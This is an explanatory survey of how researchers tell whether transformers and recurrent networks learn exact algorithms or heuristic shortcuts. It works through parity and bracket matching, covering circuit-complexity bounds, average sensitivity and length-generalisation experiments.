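# Heuristics and algorithms in neural sequence models: parity, bracket matching, primality and related tasks

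## What it means for a network to learn a rule or a shortcut

A neural network learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the known answers, but it does not force the network to learn the rule that produced those answers. Several rules usually fit the examples, and some are much simpler than the real one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but miss a cow on a beach, because they rely on grass to identify cows.

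Nobody can write down an exact rule for what counts as a cow, so it is hard to measure how far a network falls short of that rule. Researchers therefore also study small formal tasks with a known answer for every input, such as parity (whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones), bracket matching, primality, multiplication of long numbers, tracking an object through a series of swaps, and deciding whether a path joins two points of a graph. These tasks are global, which means the answer can depend on every position of the input. The networks are sequence models, which read a string of symbols and output a label or the next symbol.

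An *algorithm* for such a task is a procedure that gives the right answer on every input of any length. A *heuristic* is a rule that uses only part of the input, or a crude summary of it, and is often right but fails on an identifiable class of inputs.

### Why a high test score settles little

Machine learning researchers usually shuffle the data, train on one part and test on the rest. The test inputs are *in-distribution*, meaning that they come from the same source as the training inputs, in the same proportions. This kind of test can detect a network that has only memorised its examples, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on nearly all inputs from that source.

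In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so shape, position or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to sort the pictures correctly. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the label, which showed that it had learned position.

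The majority vote makes the point in numbers. Take strings of 11 random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ask which symbol is more common. Now consider the rule "answer with the first bit". The other ten bits tie five to five in 252 of their 1,024 arrangements; the first bit then decides the vote, so the rule is right. In the remaining 772 arrangements the other ten bits settle the matter among themselves, and the first bit agrees with them half the time. The rule is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 252/2048, or 62%. Taking the majority of the first three bits gives 69%, of five bits 75%, of seven 81%, of nine 88%. Partial information pays, and each further bit or two pays a little more, so a training procedure that works by small improvements has a slope to climb. (Parity offers no such slope.)

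A score of 75% is clearly too low to count as mastery, but the same rule can score much higher on strings from a different source. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a string leans towards ones or zeros, and each bit then follows the lean with probability 90%. The five-bit rule now scores 99% on both training and test strings. On a test of a hundred strings, it would make about one mistake, while a network that counts all eleven bits would make none. The rule still fails on the same strings as before, those whose first five bits have a different majority from the whole string, but these strings are now rare.

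Test inputs are *out-of-distribution* if they come from a different source than the training inputs or appear in different proportions. Most of what researchers know about learned rules comes from tests on such inputs. An uneven mix of answers can also inflate a network's score. If nine in ten test cases have the answer "no", a network that always outputs "no" scores 90%. *Balanced accuracy* prevents this by using equal numbers of yes and no cases, so that guessing scores 50%.

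The *average sensitivity* of a task also helps to predict how useful a partial view of the input is. It is the number of positions at which changing one symbol changes the answer, averaged over all inputs. For the 11-bit majority, 924 of the 2,048 strings split six to five, and flipping any one of the six majority bits in those strings reverses the vote. No single flip changes the answer on the other strings, so the average is 924 × 6 / 2048, or about 2.7 of the 11 positions. For parity, the average is all 11 positions because every flip changes the answer.

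### Transformers and recurrent networks

A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, turns each input symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position computes a weight for each position and takes the weighted average of their vectors, a step called *attention*. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. This design suits majority, the task of deciding whether more than half the bits are ones, because the last position can weight every bit equally to get the fraction of ones, then compare it with one half. One layer is enough for inputs of any length, as long as the arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish fractions just above one half from those just below it.

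The number of layers limits how many steps the network can carry out one after another. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a string of 10,000 symbols gets no more successive steps than a string of ten.

A *recurrent network* reads the symbols one by one and updates a fixed-size memory after each. The update is $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, $h_t$ is the memory after reading it, and $g$ is the same function at every step. For majority, the memory can hold the number of ones minus the number of zeros so far. The number of successive steps grows with the input, but the memory is a bottleneck because everything needed later has to fit into it. This makes it hard for recurrent networks to copy a long text or look up a detail from far back. Some recent language models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues,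 2026) trained a model of 7 billion parameters with three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

A transformer answers in a *single pass* when it runs through its layers once and outputs the answer. With a *chain of thought*, it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before answering. Each symbol it writes adds another run through the layers, so the number of layers no longer limits how many successive steps it can take.

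### What a network can compute and what training finds

*Expressivity* concerns whether some setting of a network's weights computes a task, and *learnability* concerns whether training on examples finds such weights. The equal-weights construction for majority establishes only expressivity, because it gives suitable weights without showing whether training would find them. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, observe that theorists have done much work on expressivity and little on learnability.

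Training can fail to find weights that compute a function even when such weights exist. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, found that transformers reliably learn majority at moderate lengths but in practice fail to learn parity, although suitable weights exist for both. The remedy for a failure therefore depends on its cause. If no suitable weights exist, more data of the same kind will not help, and the network needs a different architecture or a chain of thought. If they exist and training missed them, different examples or different starting weights might be enough.

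Most known limits on expressivity come from circuit complexity, which sorts problems by the circuits of logic gates that solve them. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. In the three classes that matter here, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length $n$. AC0 contains the problems solvable at constant depth with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR take any number of inputs. TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of $n$, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Each class contains the one before it. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, and most theorists believe NC1 is strictly larger than TC0.

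Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in TC0 if its internal numbers have about log $n$ bits of precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, sketch the usual argument, which replaces each component of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. The combined circuit has fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed, and it needs counting gates because attention averages over $n$ positions.

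The bound depends on the precision assumption, as majority again shows. Two strings of $n$ bits that differ by one vote have averages that differ by 1/$n$, and telling those apart takes about log $n$ bits of precision. With a fixed number of bits, the network can't make this distinction on long strings, and the bound tightens to AC0. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC0 bound to precision far beyond anything practical. Other modelling choices seem to matter less. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with blank symbols appended as working space and finds that precision and depth determine the complexity class, while the type of attention and the width of the vectors hardly affect it.

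This result concerns perfect answers on long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may well solve a harder problem while $n$ is small. Their theorem also does not cover models that read back their own output. Concluding that a particular task is impossible requires assuming an unproved conjecture, usually that TC0 and NC1 differ, because nobody has shown unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0 (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*). The same paper extends the TC0 bound to several popular models that look recurrent but whose simplified updates allow parallel training, so a recurrent formula does not guarantee the power of step-by-step computation.

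A proof that a network cannot solve a task perfectly in a single pass does not imply a low test score, because a heuristic may come close. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit reaches on a given distribution of inputs. Some tasks that no such circuit solves completely still have a ceiling near 100%, because hard inputs are rare. For other tasks, the ceiling is no better than guessing.

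### How researchers tell which rule a network learned

The three main methods for telling a rule from a shortcut are to test the network on longer inputs, to build inputs on which a suspected heuristic must fail, and to inspect the network's internals. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) used all three on one task in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, varying only the random starting weights between runs. The trained networks sorted lists of that length perfectly.

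When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer after training, some networks kept their full accuracy and the rest dropped to around zero. The researchers call the first group single-stage and the second two-stage. On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks failed. The single-stage networks also failed on scrambled lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56, even when the lists were short. The two-stage networks sorted these lists correctly.

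Random lists of 16 numbers from a wide range almost never consist of consecutive numbers, so the ordinary score did not reveal the weakness. In longer lists from the same range, the numbers are closer together, and a list as long as the range contains only consecutive numbers. The tests on longer lists and on consecutive numbers therefore exposed the same weakness.

The most common of these tests is *length generalisation*, staying correct on inputs longer than any in training, since an algorithm by definition works at every length. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 symbols, and it then counted almost perfectly at length 100. A collapse on longer inputs is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because many transformers attach a label to each position, and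 labels beyond the training length are new to the network whatever rule it learned. Gatmiry and colleagues left such labels out for this reason.

Inputs built to expose a particular heuristic avoid this problem because they can be the same length as the training inputs. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a transformer was almost perfect on random graphs but almost always wrong on graphs of the same size made of two separate chains. However, researchers must first guess the heuristic, and passing the test rules out only that one.

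Inspecting a network has also often required guessing its mechanism first. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) notes that the researchers who recovered a transformer's method for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) had to hypothesise that method before they could check for it; the paper proposes an automated procedure instead. Knowing the mechanism does not by itself show whether it is exact. In the sorting experiment, the more elaborate, two-stage solution carried over to longer lists, but when Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage solutions did better.

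Finite tests cannot show that a network is correct on every input of every length, and Zhou and colleagues do not expect trained transformers to be perfect at unlimited length, because of rounding and noise in training. Saying that a network "learned the algorithm" is therefore best understood as a claim about how far outside its training data the network stays correct. The claim is strongest when inspecting the network explains why it stays correct.

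### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change, which makes it a heuristic. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use the word for a network that exactly reproduces a process of $T$ steps with far fewer than $T$ layers. For example, adding up all the bits at once and then checking whether the sum is even is a shortcut in this sense, and it always gives the right answer. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the networks that Liu and colleagues trained often failed on unfamiliar inputs, even though an exact solution of the same depth exists. Below, "shortcut" always means a heuristic, and "shallow solution" means an exact computation with few layers.

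## Parity: no partial view of the input helps

The parity of a string of bits is whether its number of 1s is even or odd. For example, 10110 has three 1s, so its parity is odd. A short, exact algorithm starts with the answer "even", reads the bits one at a time, and switches the answer whenever it reads a 1. It needs one bit of memory and works on strings of any length, so it is surprising when a large network fails at parity.

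### Why a missing bit leaves only a guess

Suppose each bit comes from a fair coin toss and a rule uses every bit except one. If the missing bit is 0, the answer is the parity of the other bits, and if it is 1, the answer is the opposite. Both cases are equally likely whatever the other bits are, so the rule is right half the time, as often as a rule that ignores the string. In the 11-bit majority vote, a rule that used nine bits scored 88%. In 11-bit parity, a rule that uses ten bits scores 50%, and using the eleventh raises the score to 100%, so training cannot improve accuracy gradually by using one more bit at a time.

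A rule that reads every bit but keeps only a crude summary, such as whether ones outnumber zeros, can do a little better than chance. Of the 1,024 strings of 11 bits with more ones than zeros, 638 have an even number of ones, so answering "even" for those 1,024 strings and "odd" for the rest is right 62% of the time. This advantage shrinks as the strings get longer. The best rule of this kind is right 54% of the time at 101 bits and 51% at 1,001. The advantage is too small to make the rule a useful heuristic, but it matters for training, as explained below.

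The argument also depends on each bit being equally likely to be zero or one. If each bit is a one only 10% of the time, a rule that misses one bit can assume it is zero and be right 90% of the time. With ten bits missing, assuming they are all zero gives 55% accuracy. So a network that does better than chance on parity without reading the whole string is relying on an uneven distribution of strings.

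### Average sensitivity

The average sensitivity of a yes/no function $f$ of $n$ bits, written $\mathrm{as}_n(f)$, is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity this is $n$, the largest value possible. For majority it is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, because only strings near a tie are sensitive, and these become rarer as $n$ grows. At $n = 100$, the average sensitivity is about 8 for majority and 100 for parity. At $n = 10{,}000$, it is about 80 for majority and 10,000 for parity.

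*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses the fact that every function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the positions. For a yes/no function, the squared weights add up to 1, and the average sensitivity is the average subset size, with each subset weighted by its squared weight. A function with low average sensitivity therefore consists mostly of parities over few bits. Full parity is a single term over all $n$ bits, so its average sensitivity is $n$, the maximum.

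### Searching for an unknown parity

Learning theorists usually study a harder version of the task, in which the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. With $n$ bits there are $2^n$ possible subsets, and the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings. A learner that has found 19 of 20 relevant positions therefore scores 50%, the same as one that has found none. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that a wrong guess gives no feedback about which of its positions are right.

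Slightly more than $n$ random examples are enough to identify the correct subset, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. If the labels contain no errors, the subset is also easy to compute. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in $n$ unknowns, where each unknown is 1 if its position belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise, and Gaussian elimination solves such a system quickly.

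At each step, gradient descent averages some quantity over a batch of examples to decide how to change the weights, rather than solving equations. The *statistical query* model describes such learners. The learner picks a function of a single labelled example, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average over all examples, up to an error $\tau$. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squared correlations of any such function with all $2^n$ parities add up to at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ candidate parities can therefore produce a reply that differs by more than $\tau$ from what random labels would give, so each query tests only a few candidates and leaves exponentially many untested.

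Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, turn this into a bound for a simplified form of gradient descent, which updates one weight at a time from a fresh batch of $B$ examples. To beat guessing by a margin $\epsilon$, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{2^n \epsilon^2}{B^{3/2}}$$

steps or more. With 100 bits, batches of 1,000 and a margin of ten percentage points, that comes to about $4 \times 10^{23}$ steps, leaving a constant factor aside. In their experiments, transformers trained on the parity of ten hidden positions fitted the training data but stayed at chance on new strings, even with 100,000 examples.

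The bound is much weaker when few positions matter. With $k$ relevant positions there are roughly $n^k$ candidates instead of $2^n$, and Barak and colleagues found that ordinary training comes close to this weaker bound. They trained several kinds of small network, including transformers, on strings of up to 30 bits with two to four relevant positions, using fresh examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, each kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, although the transformers needed batches of at least 16 examples. On larger problems, the number of steps grew faster than the small cases suggested.

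The error in these runs typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. According to Barak and colleagues' analysis, the average gradient is slightly different at the relevant positions from the start, and training amplifies the difference long before the error falls. They saw no early success in a million runs, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed early. This hidden progress is consistent with the zero-information argument, because a network with nonlinear units can contain a faint trace of the right parity among many other terms while its answers are still at chance.

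The bound does not apply to the full parity, which covers all the bits. There is only one candidate, so there is nothing to search for and the number of queries needed is trivially small (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024). Whether gradient descent learns the full parity then depends on the starting weights. The same paper, *Learning High-Degree Parities*, analyses a two-layer network without attention. If its first-layer weights start as random choices of +1 and −1, training reaches perfect accuracy in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. If they start as draws from a normal distribution and everything else stays the same, the network stays at chance after any polynomial number of steps. The proof that the +1 and −1 start works for the full parity allows random errors of only up to about $1/n$ in each weight.

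The 62% rule explains the difference. A unit with weights of +1 and −1 effectively counts how many bits match a fixed pattern. After a threshold, this count has a weak correlation with parity, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and training can combine many such correlations into the exact answer. Uneven weights make the count inexact, and the correlation becomes exponentially small. The hardness of unknown parities therefore can't alone explain a transformer's failure on ordinary parity. The cause must lie in the architecture or in how training changes its weights.

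### Which transformers can compute parity

Minsky and Papert studied which functions can be expressed by a perceptron, an early network that compares a weighted sum of input features with a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969) they proved that a perceptron for parity needs at least one feature that depends on all $n$ inputs. If each feature depends on at most $k$ inputs, averaging the weighted sum over all orderings of the bits gives a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the number of ones. For parity, this polynomial must cross the threshold every time the number of ones rises by one, $n$ times in all. A polynomial of degree at most $k$ can cross it at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

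The first results on transformers were also negative, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) recounts. Hahn proved in 2020 that no constant-depth transformer computes parity if each attention head attends to a single position, a simplification known as hard attention. Hao and colleagues later showed that such transformers compute only functions in AC0, which consists of those computable by constant-depth circuits without counting gates and does not include parity.

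Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many positions. For these, Hahn showed that without layer normalisation (a rescaling step described below), flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most an amount of order $1/n$. A transformer that computes parity would have to reverse its answer in response to that small change, so its confidence falls as strings get longer. Its answer can still be correct, though, and the TC0 bound for soft attention does not rule out parity, since circuits with counting gates compute it easily.

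Chiang and Cholak confirmed this with an explicit two-layer construction in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022). The first layer averages the bits to get $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones. Each position is labelled $i/n$, where $i$ is its place in the string, so the network can mark the position where $i = k$. In the second layer, one attention head attends to the even positions and another to the odd ones, and the parity of $k$ is determined by which head finds the marked position. The weights are the same for every length, but each position's label changes with $n$, whereas most transformers give a position the same label in a short string as in a long one.

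Later constructions removed some unrealistic features but introduced others. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, used three layers and labels that do not depend on the input length. Every position in their network must attend to every other, whereas in most language models a position attends only to what comes before it. Yang and colleagues found a two-layer version that respects this restriction, but it requires hard attention and a form of layer normalisation that does not work with gradient training.

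The four-layer network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoids all of these. It uses soft attention, no layer normalisation, and position labels that grow no faster than a power of the position, and it works whether or not later positions are visible. It again finds the position $k$ whose number equals the count of ones. Two layers turn the count into a form that attention can use, and the next layer concentrates nearly all its attention on position $k$, where the value is +1 if $k$ is even and −1 if $k$ is odd.

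This works only if the number of 1s is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of $n$. The network therefore splits the string into a fixed even number of interleaved pieces and adds a 1 to each. Each piece then contains at least one 1 but not too many, and the overall parity stays the same because the number of added 1s is even. Three layers find the parities of all the pieces in parallel, and the last of these layers also combines the results.

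### Why one layer is not enough

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that a single layer cannot compute parity, which had been an open question. The proof uses average sensitivity and holds even if the network's numbers have unlimited precision.

In a one-layer transformer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. Fix the last bit and consider one head. Its output is a weighted sum of vectors divided by the sum of the weights. The term for position $i$ depends on that position's bit $x_i$ and on nothing else in the rest of the string. Since $x_i$ is either 0 or 1, each term has the form $a_i + b_i x_i$. The head's output is thus a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits:

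$$\frac{\gamma + \sum_i (a_i + b_i x_i)}{\rho + \sum_i (c_i + d_i x_i)}$$

The small network that follows attention consists of additions, multiplications by fixed weights, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its size does not grow with $n$. Whether the transformer outputs 1 therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, each of a fixed degree. (The step from the network to polynomials uses a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg about eliminating quantifiers over the real numbers.)

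A theorem by Kane completes the argument. For a polynomial of fixed degree, the number of positions where flipping a single bit changes the polynomial's sign is at most about $\sqrt{n}$, on average over all strings and up to a power of $\log n$. A similar bound holds for a fixed number of such polynomials together. One-layer transformers therefore have average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt{n}$, far below parity's $n$. This bound is almost tight, because one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{n}$.

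The shallow solution of Liu and colleagues is compatible with this impossibility proof, because their network is built for one length and the proof concerns a single network for all lengths. Their solution adds up the bits and checks the sum within a single layer. The small network in that layer has to store the right answer for each possible sum, so it grows with the length of the string (unless it contains a periodic function such as a sine). The difference between a table that grows and a fixed set of weights matters a great deal for trained networks.

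### Solutions that the slightest error destroys

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their construction, but the networks did not learn parity. The construction's extreme sensitivity to a single weight may help explain why. When they moved the weight that computes $k/n$ away from its correct value of 1, both the accuracy and the loss (the error measure that training minimises) changed sharply.

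Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility affects transformers for parity in general. Their proof relies on *layer normalisation*, a standard step that subtracts the mean from the vector at each position and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. If the numbers are nearly equal, the division greatly magnifies their differences. A network for parity needs this magnification because averaging over $n$ positions shrinks the influence of each bit to about $1/n$.

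For a given string, take the largest magnification in each layer and multiply these factors together. Call the result the blowup. Hahn and Rofin show that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{blowup}^2] \;\geq\; \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $C$ depends on the size of the weights and position labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all strings. For majority the right-hand side does not grow with $n$. For parity it grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, so longer strings demand larger weights or a larger blowup.

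A large blowup makes the network brittle. It occurs only where the numbers in a vector are nearly equal, and a small change to the weights can separate them. The blowup then shrinks, and the network loses its sensitivity to single bits. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin shift all the weights except the position labels by a small distance in a random direction and take the mean squared change in the output, where correct outputs are +1 and −1. They prove that for a wide enough network that computes $f$, the change on long strings is at least about $\mathrm{as}_n(f)/n$, however small the shift. For parity this ratio is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. For majority it goes to zero, so the theorem does not imply that the network is brittle.

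For a given string length, a small enough shift in the weights does no harm, but any fixed shift can be expected to ruin the network once strings are long enough. Training never lands exactly on a perfect set of weights, so even a network very close to a perfect solution will probably fail on long enough strings. Training on short strings therefore does little to move the network closer.

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction on transformers trained at fixed lengths between 4 and 30, with ten runs for each length and task. The sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority, the average of the bits, and reporting the first bit. In the runs on 25-bit parity that eventually succeeded, the sharpness jumped when the loss suddenly fell.

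They also generated random yes/no functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had them label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and training on fewer examples lowered the sensitivity further. When several functions fit the training data, transformers tend to learn one that depends on few bits at a time.

The theorem describes the loss landscape around a solution, not the course of training, and it does not give a length at which a network will fail. Hahn and Rofin proved it for transformers in which every position attends to every other, and left open whether the usual restriction to earlier positions changes the result. The theorem also requires $C$ to stay bounded as strings grow, so it does not cover the four-layer construction, whose position labels grow as fast as the tenth power of the position.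 This does not make the construction easier to learn. To tell position $k$ from its neighbours in a string of 1,000 bits, the third layer needs a value from the second with a relative error of roughly one in a million.

### What trained transformers do instead

Transformers can still learn parity well at moderate lengths if their training includes easy cases. Liu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on random 100-bit strings to output the parity of every prefix, from the first bit alone to the whole string. The short prefixes are the easy cases. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings. That network was trained on at most a million of the $2^{100}$ possible strings, so it could not have reached this accuracy by memorising them. But training was erratic, and some runs lost accuracy as they went on.

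The same networks became less accurate as the researchers moved the share of ones away from one half. Sorting the test strings by their number of ones showed that the failures came at counts that were rare or absent in training. Of 100-bit strings generated by fair coin tosses, 99.8% have between 35 and 65 ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks probably count the ones and then convert the count into an answer. If the second step uses a table with one entry per count, training does not set the entries for counts that never appeared. This would also explain occasional errors on ordinary test strings, since a few of those have unusual counts.

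Such a rule reads every bit, as parity requires. With a complete table, it would be an exact shallow solution for strings up to that length, but gaps in the table make it a heuristic that fails on strings whose counts are missing.

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in pretrained language models. They trained four versions of Google's LaMDA, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of 3 to 40. All four failed outside the training range, and size made little difference. The team then fixed the length at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, with 10 to 20 in training and 1 to 30 in testing. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and about 50% outside it. Since every string had the same length, unfamiliar position labels cannot explain the drop.

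The errors behind the 50% followed a regular pattern. On strings with too many or too few ones, the models tended to give the same answer every time, so they were nearly always right at one count and nearly always wrong at the next. Training loss also did not predict how well a network would extrapolate. Anil and colleagues report that models with the same architecture, data and training loss performed very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

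Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) separate length from count most clearly. They introduced *ALTA*, a programming language whose compiler turns programs into transformer weights. One of their parity programs counts the ones and looks up the answer. Its attention head spreads its weight equally over all the ones and a start marker, and averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere, so with $k$ ones the result is $1/(k+1)$. The small network that follows has a separate rule for each value. For example, it maps 1/20 (19 ones) to odd and 1/21 (20 ones) to even. A second program passes the running parity from each position to the next, one position per layer.

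Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. The transformers had 8 or 40 layers, with or without weights shared across layers, and encoded positions as either absolute labels or relative distances. For comparison, they trained other networks to reproduce each internal step of one of the programs. The compiler supplied the attention weights for these networks, which learned only the rest.

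| Training | Up to 20 bits | Over 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, relative positions | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| Ordinary, absolute positions | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| Steps of the counting program | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Steps of the bit-by-bit program, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of the bit-by-bit program, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

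Shaw and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way with relative positions had a little success on longer strings, but only on those with no more ones than the training strings. Beyond 20 ones, these networks always gave the same answer, as LaMDA had done. Networks trained on the counting program had more success on long strings, but none with numbers of ones they had not seen in training.

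The last row shows that strings of up to 20 bits contain enough information to learn a rule that works at twice that length, provided that training also shows the intermediate steps and that positions are relative. A 40-layer transformer with the same weights in every layer can implement the bit-by-bit method, at least for strings of up to 40 bits, but ordinary training did not produce it. Simplicity, measured by program length, does not predict the outcome either. After removing everything that the training strings never use, the bit-by-bit program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31, but the trained networks resembled the counting program, which needs only one layer.

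Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) obtained similar results in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*. A standard transformer trained on strings of up to 40 bits scored between 50% and 52% on lengths from 41 to 500. At the training length, it scored 99.6% with equal shares of ones and zeros, 98.4% when only a tenth of the bits were ones, and 77% when nine tenths were ones. A lookup table based on the number of ones would produce this pattern, because 40-bit strings with few ones have the same count as many shorter training strings, but a count around 36 almost never occurs in training.

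Chi and colleagues then changed the architecture so that it could not count the whole string at once. Each layer combines only two neighbouring pieces, all layers use the same weights, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length, reaching about nine for 500 bits. Trained on the same short strings, the model scored 100% on lengths up to 500 in all three runs, and changing the share of ones made no difference. Combining two parities involves only four cases, and training covers all of them. When each layer combined three pieces instead of two, the average score fell to 89%, although the best run was still perfect. Writing out the running parity as a chain of thought also replaces one highly sensitive decision with many easy ones, but it takes a step for every bit.

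## Bracket matching: when counting passes for parsing

A string of brackets is valid if all its brackets can be paired, each opening bracket with a later closing bracket of the same type, so that no two pairs cross. The brackets in program code and arithmetic formulas follow this rule, and researchers use valid strings as a simple model of nested structure in language. They call the set of valid strings with $k$ types of bracket Dyck-$k$. The exact procedure for checking a string is short for any $k$, but it needs far more memory for two types than for one.

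With one type of bracket, a depth counter is enough. It starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each `(` and goes down by 1 at each `)`. The string is valid if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. On `()(())` the counter reads 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string is valid. On `())(()` it reads 1, 0, −1, and the procedure can stop there because the third symbol has no opening bracket to match and no later symbol can supply one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, states the rule as two conditions, that every prefix must contain at least as many opening as closing brackets and that the totals for the whole string must be equal. The string `())(()` has equal totals but fails the prefix condition.

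With several types of bracket, the procedure needs a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end. It adds each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the last item, which must be of the same type. The string is valid if every closing bracket matches the item it removes and the stack is empty at the end.

| Step | `[()]` | `([)]` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add `[` | add `(` |
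| 2 | add `(`, stack is now `[(` | add `[`, stack is now `([` |
| 3 | `)` matches `(`, stack is now `[` | `)` does not match `[`, reject |
| 4 | `]` matches `[`, stack is empty, accept | |

A separate depth counter for each bracket type cannot replace the stack. The string `([)]` is invalid because its pairs cross, but the counters would accept it because each type is balanced on its own.

For strings of length 40 with one type of bracket, the depth counter needs values from 0 to 20, which fit into 5 bits. With two types of bracket, the first 20 symbols can be any of about a million sequences of opening brackets. Each requires a different ending, so a procedure that reads from left to right needs 20 bits. If nesting is limited to four levels, there are 31 possible stacks of unclosed brackets, and 5 bits are enough for strings of any length.

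### How the choice of test strings sets the score

The heuristic "accept if there are as many opening as closing brackets" accepts every valid string, so its score depends on which invalid strings the tester picks. Of all strings of 40 brackets of one type, 12.5% have equal counts. Only one in 21 of these is valid, and the rest make up 12% of all invalid strings. If the tester draws invalid strings at random, the heuristic rejects 88% of them, which averaged with its 100% on valid strings gives a balanced accuracy of 94%. If the tester uses only invalid strings with equal counts, the heuristic accepts them all and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

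Rules that use only the ends of the string also score well above chance, as the balanced accuracies at length 40 show:

| Accept if | Random invalid strings | Invalid strings with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| the counts are equal | 94% | 50% |
| the first bracket opens | 75% | 76% |
| the first bracket opens and the last closes | 88% | 89% |
| all of these hold | 99% | 89% |
| the depth counter accepts | 100% | 100% |

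The rule that ignores the middle 38 symbols does worse than counting on random strings but much better on strings with equal counts, so the choice of test set can reverse the ranking of the two heuristics. To bring all four heuristics down to 50%, the tester needs invalid strings like `())(()`, which have equal counts, start with an opening bracket and end with a closing one. The counting heuristic still scores 100% if the tester makes invalid strings in the more obvious way, by flipping one bracket in a valid string, because the counts then differ by two.

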